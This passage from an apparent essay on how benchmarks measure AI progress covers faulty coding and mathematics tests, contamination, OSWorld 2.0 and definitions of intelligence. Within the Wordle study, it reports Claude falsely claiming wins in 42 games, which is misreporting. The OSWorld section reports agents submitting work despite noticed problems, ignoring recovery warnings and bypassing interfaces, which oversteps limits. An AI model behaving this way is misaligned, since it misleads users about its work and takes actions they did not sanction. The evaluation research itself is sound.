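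If those 82 tests rejected all of a model's correct fixes, its score could not exceed about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, so flaws in the benchmark probably caused some of the remaining failures. A still higher score could be a bad sign, because a model that had memorised the original fix might pass an overly strict test that rejects other working solutions.

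OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also switched to it as models approached the ceiling of the older test. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the center describes 731 public tasks in four programming languages, compared with the older test's 500 in Python alone. But in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, but an independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* also found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tasks could be passed only by using the exact class names the original programmers had chosen.

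Faulty items can also raise scores. Epoch AI points out that a fix can pass SWE-bench Verified's tests while introducing bugs the tests don't check for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Weak tests and leaked answers make models look more able than they are, but overly strict tests have the opposite effect, so an audit that finds faults doesn't automatically support the sceptics.

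Mathematics benchmarks have errors too. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong.

Developers have also reported results on different parts of the same test. Because some of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified did not run reliably, OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of them and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that scored 75% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from about 72% to 76% on all 500, depending on the other 23. That range is large compared with a gain of six points in six months.

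### Memorised answers

SWE-bench tasks come from public code that many AI developers train models on. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fixes for at least some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

Researchers can estimate how much memorization raises a score by changing details that should not matter, such as the names and numbers in a mathematics problem, and comparing the results. A large drop suggests that the model relied on memory of the original, but the new version may also be harder. A careful study would therefore give both versions to people, or to models trained before the original appeared. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which altered items exposed inflated scores. Without such a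 comparison for a particular model, outsiders can't say how much of its score on a public benchmark comes from memory.

Small changes to a question can affect a model's performance even when no test questions have leaked. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Success on AIME therefore doesn't show that a model could solve the same kinds of problem with large numbers. Bean and colleagues also recommend testing several phrasings of each question, because language models can be sensitive to minor changes in wording that people writing exams for humans rarely need to consider.

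### The record of saturation

Benchmarks that looked hard have repeatedly become easy. SuperGLUE appeared in 2019, and in January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model had passed the human baseline. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. These two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, but corrections to 42% of the problems could not by themselves produce a rise of more than 90 points.

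This is strong evidence that models got better at very hard mathematics problems with known answers, but weaker evidence about how close they are to AGI. When a benchmark saturates, test makers usually replace it with a harder one, on which the same models score much lower. A score therefore depends partly on how new the test is, and neither 5% nor 97% measures how far models are from general intelligence.

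### Three replies to the critics

Defenders of the AGI claim say that critics keep changing the standard for intelligence. They have some historical support. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that what counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded at tasks people had considered difficult. Roitblat answers that critics changed their standards because they had learned that a task did not require general intelligence. That fairly describes chess, where people could see how the winning programs worked.

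An objection that no result could overturn would be weak. Critics can avoid this problem by saying in advance what would count against them, and Roitblat partly does. He predicted that current models would be unable to solve "insight problems", which require looking at a problem in a new way, unless someone had already published the answer. If mathematicians confirm the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that an OpenAI model proposed, that would be evidence against his prediction. But he also holds that no set of benchmarks could demonstrate generality, so no score would persuade him. He would instead want experiments designed to test whether a competence is general.

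A second reply is that human exams have the same logical gap and are still useful. Students can memorise answers too, and Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) note in *Machine Psychometrics* that psychologists have long dealt with coaching and leaked questions. Roitblat responds that human tests work because of facts about people. A child's vocabulary is evidence of the child's intelligence because children pick up words from experience, whereas a model's designers determine its vocabulary. The College Board, which runs the SAT college-admission test in the United States, says that 20 hours of practice raises scores by 115 points, and a language model can train on far more practice material than any student could complete.

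Roitblat concludes that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines. His argument supports only the weaker claim that the tests' validity for people doesn't automatically carry over to machines. Researchers could still establish validity for machines by checking whether models that score higher on the tests also do better at other things.

The third reply, that better tests can fix most of these faults, is largely true. Auditors can correct answer keys, and test makers can keep new items private and add harder ones. Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the ability being tested and separately testing side skills, such as following a required answer format. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes a way to check many benchmarks automatically by the same standard, which could make audits more common. But a replacement can have the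 same kinds of fault as the original. For example, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro five months after recommending it.

### What a perfect test would leave open

If a test's items were free of errors, kept private, hard enough to distinguish the strongest systems, and drawn at random from a clearly defined field, the objections about broken items, contamination, saturation and biased sampling would not apply. A high score would then be strong evidence of ability in that field.

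Raji and colleagues' objection would still limit what the score showed outside the field. A high score on a perfect sample of office work would be weak evidence of social understanding. How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Researchers could in principle list and sample the paid work that OpenAI's charter uses to define AGI, but not tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

Roitblat's objection would also remain logically valid, but it would matter much less in practice, because a narrow method would be unlikely to solve many varied, unseen problems. It would still matter to anyone who, like ARC Prize, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, since even a perfect score doesn't show how much training the system needed.

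## The argument for testing whole tasks and self-correction

A benchmark with sound items and hidden answers can still test the wrong part of a job. Most benchmarks give a system the difficult step, such as a proof or a diagnosis, with the surrounding work already done. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) argue in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks* that this step may not be what holds AI systems back. They work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and wanted to know how close AI agents, systems that can operate a computer by themselves, were to replacing people in work like central banking.

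### Why an exam says more about a person

Their argument starts with the prediction that researchers, given a well-defined problem and a clear measure of success, will find a way to excel at it. They expected AI systems to master even FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard questions, although the best models then scored below 10% on both. Once that happened, they wrote, "we will still find ourselves no closer to achieving AGI or superintelligence."

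They think success would mean little because an exam measures someone's knowledge only if that person can do everything else the exam requires. A student taking a mathematics exam online has to read the instructions, match each diagram to its question, work out whether a box needs a formula or a number, and go back to fix mistakes. People do these things far more reliably than they solve the problems, so a low mark usually reflects weak mathematics. Schools acknowledge that these supporting skills take effort when they give some students extra time or a quiet room. An AI system may be excellent at mathematics but poor at the supporting skills, and a benchmark that supplies every question as clean text won't reveal this.

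Perez-Cruz and Shin therefore want to test systems on complete tasks. They care most about whether a system can notice a mistake, work out what would fix it and change course. They call this "learning to experiment", because a person who runs an experiment must also prepare it, interpret the result and decide what to try next. Their example from central banking is the rapid rise in inflation in 2021. Staff could run their usual forecasting models, but they also had to recognise that circumstances had changed and look for other evidence.

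### Sixty-three games of Wordle

Their main experiment used Wordle, a New York Times puzzle in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. After each guess, each letter turns green if it is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere, and grey if it isn't in the word. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they gave 63 daily puzzles to a version of Anthropic's Claude that read screenshots and controlled the mouse and keyboard.

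Claude handled the web page well. It accepted the privacy settings, closed the instructions and clicked again when a button didn't respond. But it solved only 17 puzzles. It recognised that it had lost 4 and falsely claimed to have won the other 42. In 16 of those, it had become stuck on an invalid word. On 29 December, it guessed WALK, which has only four letters, and then typed MASH without deleting it. The row read WALKM, which the game would not accept, so its next three guesses never registered, but Claude announced that it had won with the last of them, HAPPY.

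To isolate the errors, Perez-Cruz and Shin repeated the puzzles with the chat version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, neither of which had to operate the page. They sent each model a picture of the board after every guess, along with fuller instructions.

| System | Solved | Lost and recognised it | Falsely claimed a win | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with computer use | 17 | 4 | 42 | 0 |
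| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chat | 34 | 3 | 16 | 10 (gave up) |
| OpenAI o1, chat | 50 | 1 | 5 | 7 (called the feedback wrong) |

Claude with computer use reported a win in 91% of the games it failed to solve, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 38% for o1. In seven games, o1 produced incorrect feedback by misreading the picture, then reported that the feedback was wrong without checking the picture again. When Perez-Cruz and Shin gave o1 the correct colours, they judged that it played about as well as a skilled person.

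The researchers also had Claude play two other New York Times games. In Face Quiz, it identified 37 of 52 people from photographs, six of them only after asking for a hint. The score mostly reflects which people Claude could recognise, but one failure was of the kind that interested them. When a click on "submit" didn't work, Claude didn't notice that the same photograph was still there and typed a second name after the first.

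In Flashback, the player places historical events on a timeline. Claude worked out the right order in both games it played, but once the timeline held more than three or four events, it kept placing new ones too low. It never checked the neighbouring events before confirming a move, though it could have. In the first game, it congratulated itself on earning one point for a near miss. In the second, it recognised that the low score meant a wrong placement, but kept making the same mistake. Noticing an error and correcting it are therefore separate skills, and a test should score them separately.

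### How small errors spoil a long task

OpenAI's o1 misread fewer than 2% of the letters' colours, yet it failed 13 of 63 games, or 21%. Suppose a system misreads each letter with probability *e*, the errors are independent, and a single error loses the game. The chance that an error spoils a game with *n* letters is then:

P(spoiled) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Four guesses put 20 letters on the board. If a model misreads 1% of letters, the chance that it misreads at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At a 2% error rate, the chance is about 33%. The failure rate of o1 would correspond to misreading about 1.2% of letters, which fits what Perez-Cruz and Shin observed.

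The same formula shows why they put so much weight on self-correction. A system that makes an error in 1% of its actions and never repairs one would complete a 300-action task only 5% of the time. If it repaired nine errors in ten, its effective error rate would fall to 0.1%, and it would succeed 74% of the time. Making a tenth as many errors in the first place would have the same effect, so a very accurate system would need less self-correction.

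The formula doesn't account for errors that do no harm, or for early mistakes that cause several more. It is therefore better for showing why short tests can mislead than for predicting a particular system's success rate.

### What the experiments could not separate

Perez-Cruz and Shin tested few systems, mainly on one game. OpenAI's Operator, another agent that controls a computer, played only two games, on a different Wordle site. They describe the games as easy for people but did not measure how well people play them. Many people lose at Wordle, but few would then claim to have won. A human baseline would therefore probably have made the losses look more ordinary, and the false claims even stranger.

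A more serious problem is that a system may falsely claim victory because of poor vision, such as mistaking a yellow tile for green, rather than poor judgement. Poor vision is a less likely explanation for the 16 games in which Claude was stuck on an invalid word, because its later guesses never appeared on the screen. Perez-Cruz and Shin could have separated the two causes by asking the system to list the colours in the last row before asking whether it had won. If it listed them correctly and still claimed a win, its judgement would be at fault.

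The comparison between the two versions of Claude has a similar weakness. The chat version solved twice as many puzzles, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But it had larger, clearer pictures and fuller instructions, and it didn't have to type into the page. The experiment can't show how much each of these changes helped.

### Specialists with a coordinator, and self-correction that emerges by itself

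Perez-Cruz and Shin consider the objection that whole-task tests might be unnecessary because AI may be most useful as a collection of specialized models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A coordinating model would then only have to choose which specialized model to use. Perez-Cruz and Shin reply that the coordinating model would still need to evaluate the specialized models' answers and its own choices among them.

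That is true, but checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A simple program can verify a formal mathematical proof that it could never have found. Where such checks exist, the coordinator needs little ability to criticize its own work. Their reply is stronger for work such as an expense claim with contradictory receipts, where no simple program can settle which receipt is right. Even there, the reply supports testing the coordinator and its experts together, without requiring each expert to pass a general test.

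If AGI includes self-correction, people need to test for self-correction before they can say that a system is AGI. Perez-Cruz and Shin are therefore right to call the other objection circular. The objection is that testing is unnecessary because a system that achieves AGI will have acquired self-correction along the way.

They add that current training methods, which use feedback from people or other models, won't produce some abilities unless developers train for them explicitly, but they offer no experiment to support this. In their own Wordle games, o1 corrected a few letters it had put in the wrong position but did not recheck the colours it had misread, so it had some of the self-correction they wanted but not all. Rewarding a model only for finishing a task might also encourage it to check its work, without teaching checking as a separate skill. Experiments on newer systems could test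 this.

### Complete computer tasks in 2026

The original OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks on real desktop software, and a typical one takes a person about two minutes. By August 2026, the best score on its verified version was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The benchmark's successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), was developed by a team led by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and is much closer to what Perez-Cruz and Shin had asked for. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task.

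In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It follows a written guide, finds receipts in an email account, compares them with bank records and looks up missing personal details in an old report. Partway through, a new email arrives and changes what the agent should do. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask a simulated user before submitting.

The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each, which a grader applies to the final result. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that used the benchmark, gives formulas for the two ways of reporting the results. If sᵢ is the share of credit earned on task *i*, and there are *N* tasks:

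partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that completes half the tasks and earns no credit on the rest has a partial score of 50% and a full completion rate of 50%. An agent that earns half the credit on every task has the same partial score, but its full completion rate is zero.

Snorkel AI, one of the project's partners, collects later scores on its results page, *OSWorld 2.0*, and the vendor Steel.dev also collects them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only a partial score for that model.

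| System | Full completion | Partial score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Benchmark makers' run, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark makers' run, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Lower of two Snorkel AI entries at maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Higher of the two entries |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
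| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's run on tasks that need no internet access |

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on a subset of 82 tasks, not the share of tasks it finished. Other systems with partial scores between 68% and 74% fully completed 28% to 39% of the tasks they attempted, so Astra's score gives only a rough idea of how many it finished.

The best full-completion score has risen since June by either 11 or 24 percentage points, depending on which of the two entries for Claude Opus 5 is used. Snorkel AI doesn't explain why the entries differ. The makers also changed some tasks and grading in August, so part of the rise may come from those changes. Even on the higher figure, the best agent left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

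The June results also don't fit a simple model in which errors compound independently. If every task had 27 checkpoints and Claude Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each one, it would complete less than one task in a million. It completed about one in five, so its errors must have been concentrated in particular tasks. Models still did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

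*OSWorld 2.0* supports Perez-Cruz and Shin's point about exams more directly by comparing what people and agents find hard. Of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for the agents (average credit above 70%), and 44% were hard (average credit below 30%). One difficulty was closing a moving pop-up window, which had shifted by the time the agent clicked on it. The human times came from two annotators per task, so the comparison, like the Wordle study, lacks a broad human baseline.

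Self-correction was still weak. Some agents noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. In a purchasing task, new messages changed the budget and the approved suppliers, but agents carried on with decisions based on the old rules. Agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them. That figure is limited evidence on its own, because an agent that made few errors would also spend little time on repairs, and it excludes verification, which made up about 10% of activity.

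When agents did change their approach, they sometimes made things worse. One agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its document recovery warnings. In about a third of 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface a person would use. A test of self-correction therefore has to examine how an agent recovers as well as whether it finishes the task.

Newer tests have similar aims. Agents' Last Exam sets professional tasks in real software and compares the finished files with hidden reference answers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported an overall pass rate of 26.2%, and an average of only 2.6% on the hardest tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on a later version with 46.9%, according to Snorkel AI, but because the versions differ, comparing this with 26.2% shows only roughly how much agents have improved. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform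 Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a November study covering six kinds of computer and phone environment, in which agents still lagged well behind people on long tasks.

Some tests also penalise inconsistency. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, that would imply about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. A company that relies on the answer every time would care more about the 62.5% than the 91%.

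### Are we "no closer"?

Perez-Cruz and Shin were right that models would soon score well on hard tests. Models nearly saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier within 19 months of their paper. They are further from saturating Humanity's Last Exam, but OpenAI lists a score of 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools.

They were also right that a model can succeed on a very hard test and still fail at ordinary work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83% of FrontierMath's hardest problems, by OpenAI's figures, but fully completed only 27% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 when Snorkel AI tested it. The two tests also don't always rank models the same way. In OpenAI's results, Sol beats Claude Opus 5 by almost 10 percentage points on those math problems but trails it on OSWorld 2.0's partial score, 65.7% to 70.2%.

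The claim that we would be "no closer" to AGI was too strong. As models mastered the hard exams, agents also got better at long computer tasks, which is progress under any definition of AGI that includes human work. This is true whether the same advances raised both kinds of score or developers trained for each separately.

The claim also creates a problem for Perez-Cruz and Shin's proposal. OSWorld 2.0 is a well-defined problem with a clear metric, so by their reasoning someone will eventually beat it. If beating it would bring us closer to AGI, a clear metric can't be what makes a test uninformative. If it wouldn't, whole-task tests have the same defect as exams. Perez-Cruz and Shin say they don't want their three games to become standard tests, but researchers can compare systems fairly only by giving them the same tasks under the same rules. Their case is stronger on what a test requires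 a system to do. OSWorld 2.0 requires agents to keep track of changing information, ask for help and check finished work, while a system can pass a mathematics exam without doing most of that.

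## Intelligence defined as efficient adaptation

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that skill at a task is a product of intelligence. Suppose two agents complete the same expense claim in OSWorld 2.0, one after practising on thousands of similar claims and the other by working out what to do from one written guide. They would get the same score, but by Chollet's definition they could differ greatly in intelligence.

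### Skill and the process that produces it

Chollet imagines an engineer who works out how to solve one kind of IQ-test question and writes a program that does it. The program answers those questions correctly, but nobody expects it to answer any others. The engineer could do the same for many unfamiliar problems, so Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineer rather than the program.

In people, skill is usually good evidence of intelligence, because a strong chess player must have learned the game using abilities that also help with other tasks. A machine's makers can give it the same skill by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by training it on more data. Chollet says both methods let developers "buy" skill. In the simplest case, a program stores a huge number of situations, each with the right action, and copies the action from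 the stored situation that looks most similar to the present one. With enough examples it could play any video game, but it would still be useless at anything else.

His main real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

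Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar distinction. They define a skill as the ability to reach a specific goal under known conditions, and intelligence as the ability to create new skills when conditions are unknown. Skill can therefore replace intelligence completely if someone knows all the conditions in advance.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

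Chollet's definition competes with an older one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed dozens of earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which the agent tries to maximise. Almost any game, test or job fits this description. The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

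Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

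The weights reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter think people choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and they consider this the intelligent choice.

Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure because chess is only one environment among infinitely many, and a fairly complex one. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher because it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

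Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can calculate K for every environment. To be sure that a 500-bit description is the shortest, you would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs never stop running, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) warned that building a practical test from the measure "is not straightforward".

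*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. The choice of weights matters because the formula gives almost no weight to complex environments such as offices and roads.

Universal intelligence partly reflects learning, since an agent that learns quickly starts collecting rewards sooner. But it doesn't account for what the agent knew at the start, so an agent whose makers had supplied good strategies for many simple environments would get full credit for using them.

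### Chollet's formula

Chollet rates a system as less intelligent if it needs more prior knowledge or practice to reach the same level of skill. He also measures intelligence over a chosen set of tasks, which he calls a scope, instead of over all possible environments.

Chollet explains the need for a scope by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so we can reasonably call them generally fit, but none of them could survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest possible computer methods. He concludes that human intelligence is general only within a certain range of tasks, and that tests of human-like AI should cover that range.

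The other parts of his formula also use shortest programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task at the required level. H(S) is its length, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given X. If X contains most of the information needed to produce S, H(S | X) is small.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before it starts practising:

P = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S)

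Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, added up over all the steps:

E = Σ [H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data)] / H(S)

Irrelevant data adds nothing to E, and neither does repeating information the system has already absorbed. Information it failed to absorb counts again each time it appears. For a slow learner that needs all 100 steps of a course, E therefore counts all 100, but it counts only ten for a fast learner that has learned everything by then.

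Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution is still missing for someone who has both the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly in practice:

GD = H(S | best practice program, starting system) / H(S)

Chollet gives an example with points on a line. During training, the system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". A very short rule, "true if above zero", fits both points. The test point is −0.1, and its correct label is "true". The short rule gets this wrong, but a longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Handling new situations can therefore require more than the simplest rule that fits the training data.

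Put together, the formula is:

intelligence = average over the tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. The sum covers every course of practice C that gets the system to that level, with each weighted by its probability p(C). A system that reaches the level only half the time therefore gets about half the credit. Chollet calls intelligence "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", provided the tasks are valuable and involve uncertainty.

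### The same score from different amounts of practice

Suppose three systems all reach the required skill at a task every time, so a benchmark would give them the same score. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The first two systems start with 200 of those bits and must learn the other 800 from ten lessons of 80 bits each. One learns each lesson the first time. The other retains nothing from a lesson until the tenth time, so it receives 8,000 bits of information that is new to it. The third system starts with 900 bits built in and learns the last 100 through practice. For the first two systems, assume half the solution goes beyond what the starting system and the practice program supply. For the third, at most a tenth can, because the other 900 bits were built in.

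| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Pre-loaded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 at most |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.10 at most |

By this measure, the fast learner is about eight times as intelligent as the slow one and at least five times as intelligent as the pre-loaded system. Oddly, if the pre-loaded system could learn as fast as the fast learner, its makers could raise its measured intelligence by deleting most of what it knows about the task. Chollet accepts that a system that can already do a task should score poorly on it, because it has nothing left to adapt to, so the measure can't also be used to judge how useful a system is.

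Chollet wanted a definition that would help researchers build better tests, and he doesn't claim it is the only correct one. He deliberately left out computing power, time, energy and risk, which he thought mattered less for research at the time. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

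### Wang's limited resources and Bennett's artificial scientist

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, centred his definition of intelligence on adaptation long before Chollet did. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". According to *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), this means that the system is finite (it has limited memory and processing time), is open (it may face tasks and information of kinds it wasn't built for) and works in real time (it can't put off its answers indefinitely). To adapt, it must use past experience to predict what will happen and divide its limited resources among unlimited demands.

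Legg and Hutter had considered an earlier version of this definition and called the mention of resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if all real systems have limited resources, the definition doesn't need to say so. They also argued that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

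The rat example is a good argument against counting brain size or computing power, but a weaker one against counting experience, because people tend to think a child who understands a rule after two examples is brighter than one who needs fifty. Legg and Hutter partly agree, since they describe intelligence as adapting and learning as quickly as a problem allows.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), another reply to Wang, says that his definition should give slightly more weight to success at tasks, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. A system could handle its limits sensibly and still accomplish very little.

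Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, starts from Wang's definition and sets the threshold for AGI at an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to decide which questions matter, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance exploring against using what it already knows. Bennett calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more besides. This leaves many pairs unranked. If one system can do a thousand tasks and another can do only one, which isn't among the thousand, neither counts as more adaptable.

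Bennett also objects to measuring software by itself. Whether a system succeeds depends on its program, the hardware or body that runs it, and the environment, which includes the person who judges success. The same program can therefore get different results in a different body or environment. Kolmogorov complexity has a related problem, because the length of a program depends on the computer that interprets it. Legg and Hutter admit that changing this reference machine can alter how agents rank, though they expect little effect on highly intelligent ones. Bennett cites later work showing that any software agent is optimal under some choice of reference machine.

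Bennett makes the same complaint about Chollet, and it is fair with regard to program lengths. He also says that Chollet equates simplicity with generality, which is less fair, since the simplest rule fails in the example of the points on a line. Bennett proposes preferring the least restrictive rule that works. He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic this improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500% compared with preferring the simplest rule. Binary arithmetic is a very small domain, so the result may not carry over to others.

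| | Chollet | Wang | Bennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Adaptation under limits | Ability to complete a wide range of tasks |
| What counts as a cost or limit | Prior knowledge and practice | Knowledge, memory and time | Practice and energy |
| What is measured | A learning system, over a chosen scope | An information-processing system in its environment | Software, body and environment together |
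| Comparison with people | Human range of tasks | Not part of the definition | A human scientist, as the threshold for AGI |

Suppose a system learns an unfamiliar game in ten rounds but needs a data centre running for a week. Chollet's formula gives it full credit for efficiency because it used little information. Bennett would count the energy against it. Wang would ask whether it could still play adequately if it had to move within a minute.

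### Counting what an internet-trained model already knows

Applying even a perfect definition requires measuring priors and experience. The formula can't be used to do this directly, because it refers to shortest programs, which can't be computed in general. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem. Large language models are even harder to assess, because outsiders rarely know exactly what they were trained on, and it isn't obvious where prior knowledge ends and experience begins. For a new task, training on internet text would normally count as prior knowledge, and any examples in the prompt as experience. But if the task is to answer questions about chemistry, the training was also practice for the task, so it would count as experience.

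The amount of text a model has read is a poor measure of either quantity. Chollet's formula counts only *relevant* information against a system, apart from a very small penalty for storing the rest. Reading millions of restaurant reviews doesn't make a model less intelligent at geometry. Joscha Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet therefore doesn't follow from the formula alone. Supporting it would require evidence that the model needed much more relevant text than a person does to learn the same thing.

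Chollet concedes that fully measuring prior knowledge "would be generally impractical", so he proposes controlling for it through the design of the test. Designers should list the knowledge a test assumes and limit it to what people have from birth, such as the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, that small numbers can be added, and that shapes have insides and outsides. The tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, and nobody should be able to generate unlimited practice material. ARC-AGI was his attempt at such a test.

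This makes comparisons fairer but doesn't remove the problem. Chollet says that people should not use such a test to compare systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes, and any model trained on the internet has more. Taken strictly, this means the test can't measure these models' intelligence at all. A more practical interpretation is that the scores are evidence of how well a model adapts with all its knowledge, but don't show how much of its success is due to that knowledge.

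### When only the ability matters

A hospital that buys software to read X-rays has little reason to care whether it learned from ten thousand images or ten million, because the developer paid for the training once and patients benefit from accurate readings either way. Chollet agrees that task performance is a "perfectly appropriate" measure when all anyone wants is the task specified at the start.

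The hospital would begin to care about efficiency if it bought a new scanner that produced different-looking images. Software that needed ten million examples the first time might need millions more, while an efficient learner might need only a few hundred. Efficiency matters to users when conditions change or examples are scarce, which happens more often in some jobs than in others. A developer with enough money can sometimes collect data for the new conditions before customers notice.

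A system could in principle meet the economic standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter through training on specific tasks. If paid work keeps changing, though, the developer has to keep training it on new ones. In Greg Burnham's "contingent" world, where developers pay for each improvement separately, skill would keep rising but intelligence in Chollet's sense would not.

### How narrow human adaptation is

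Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree that adaptation is what matters but deny that people are a good model of it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that humans adapt well only to the kinds of task that evolution prepared them for. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, represents the peak of human adaptation to chess, yet it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him easily. They say people think he is good at chess because people in general are bad at it.

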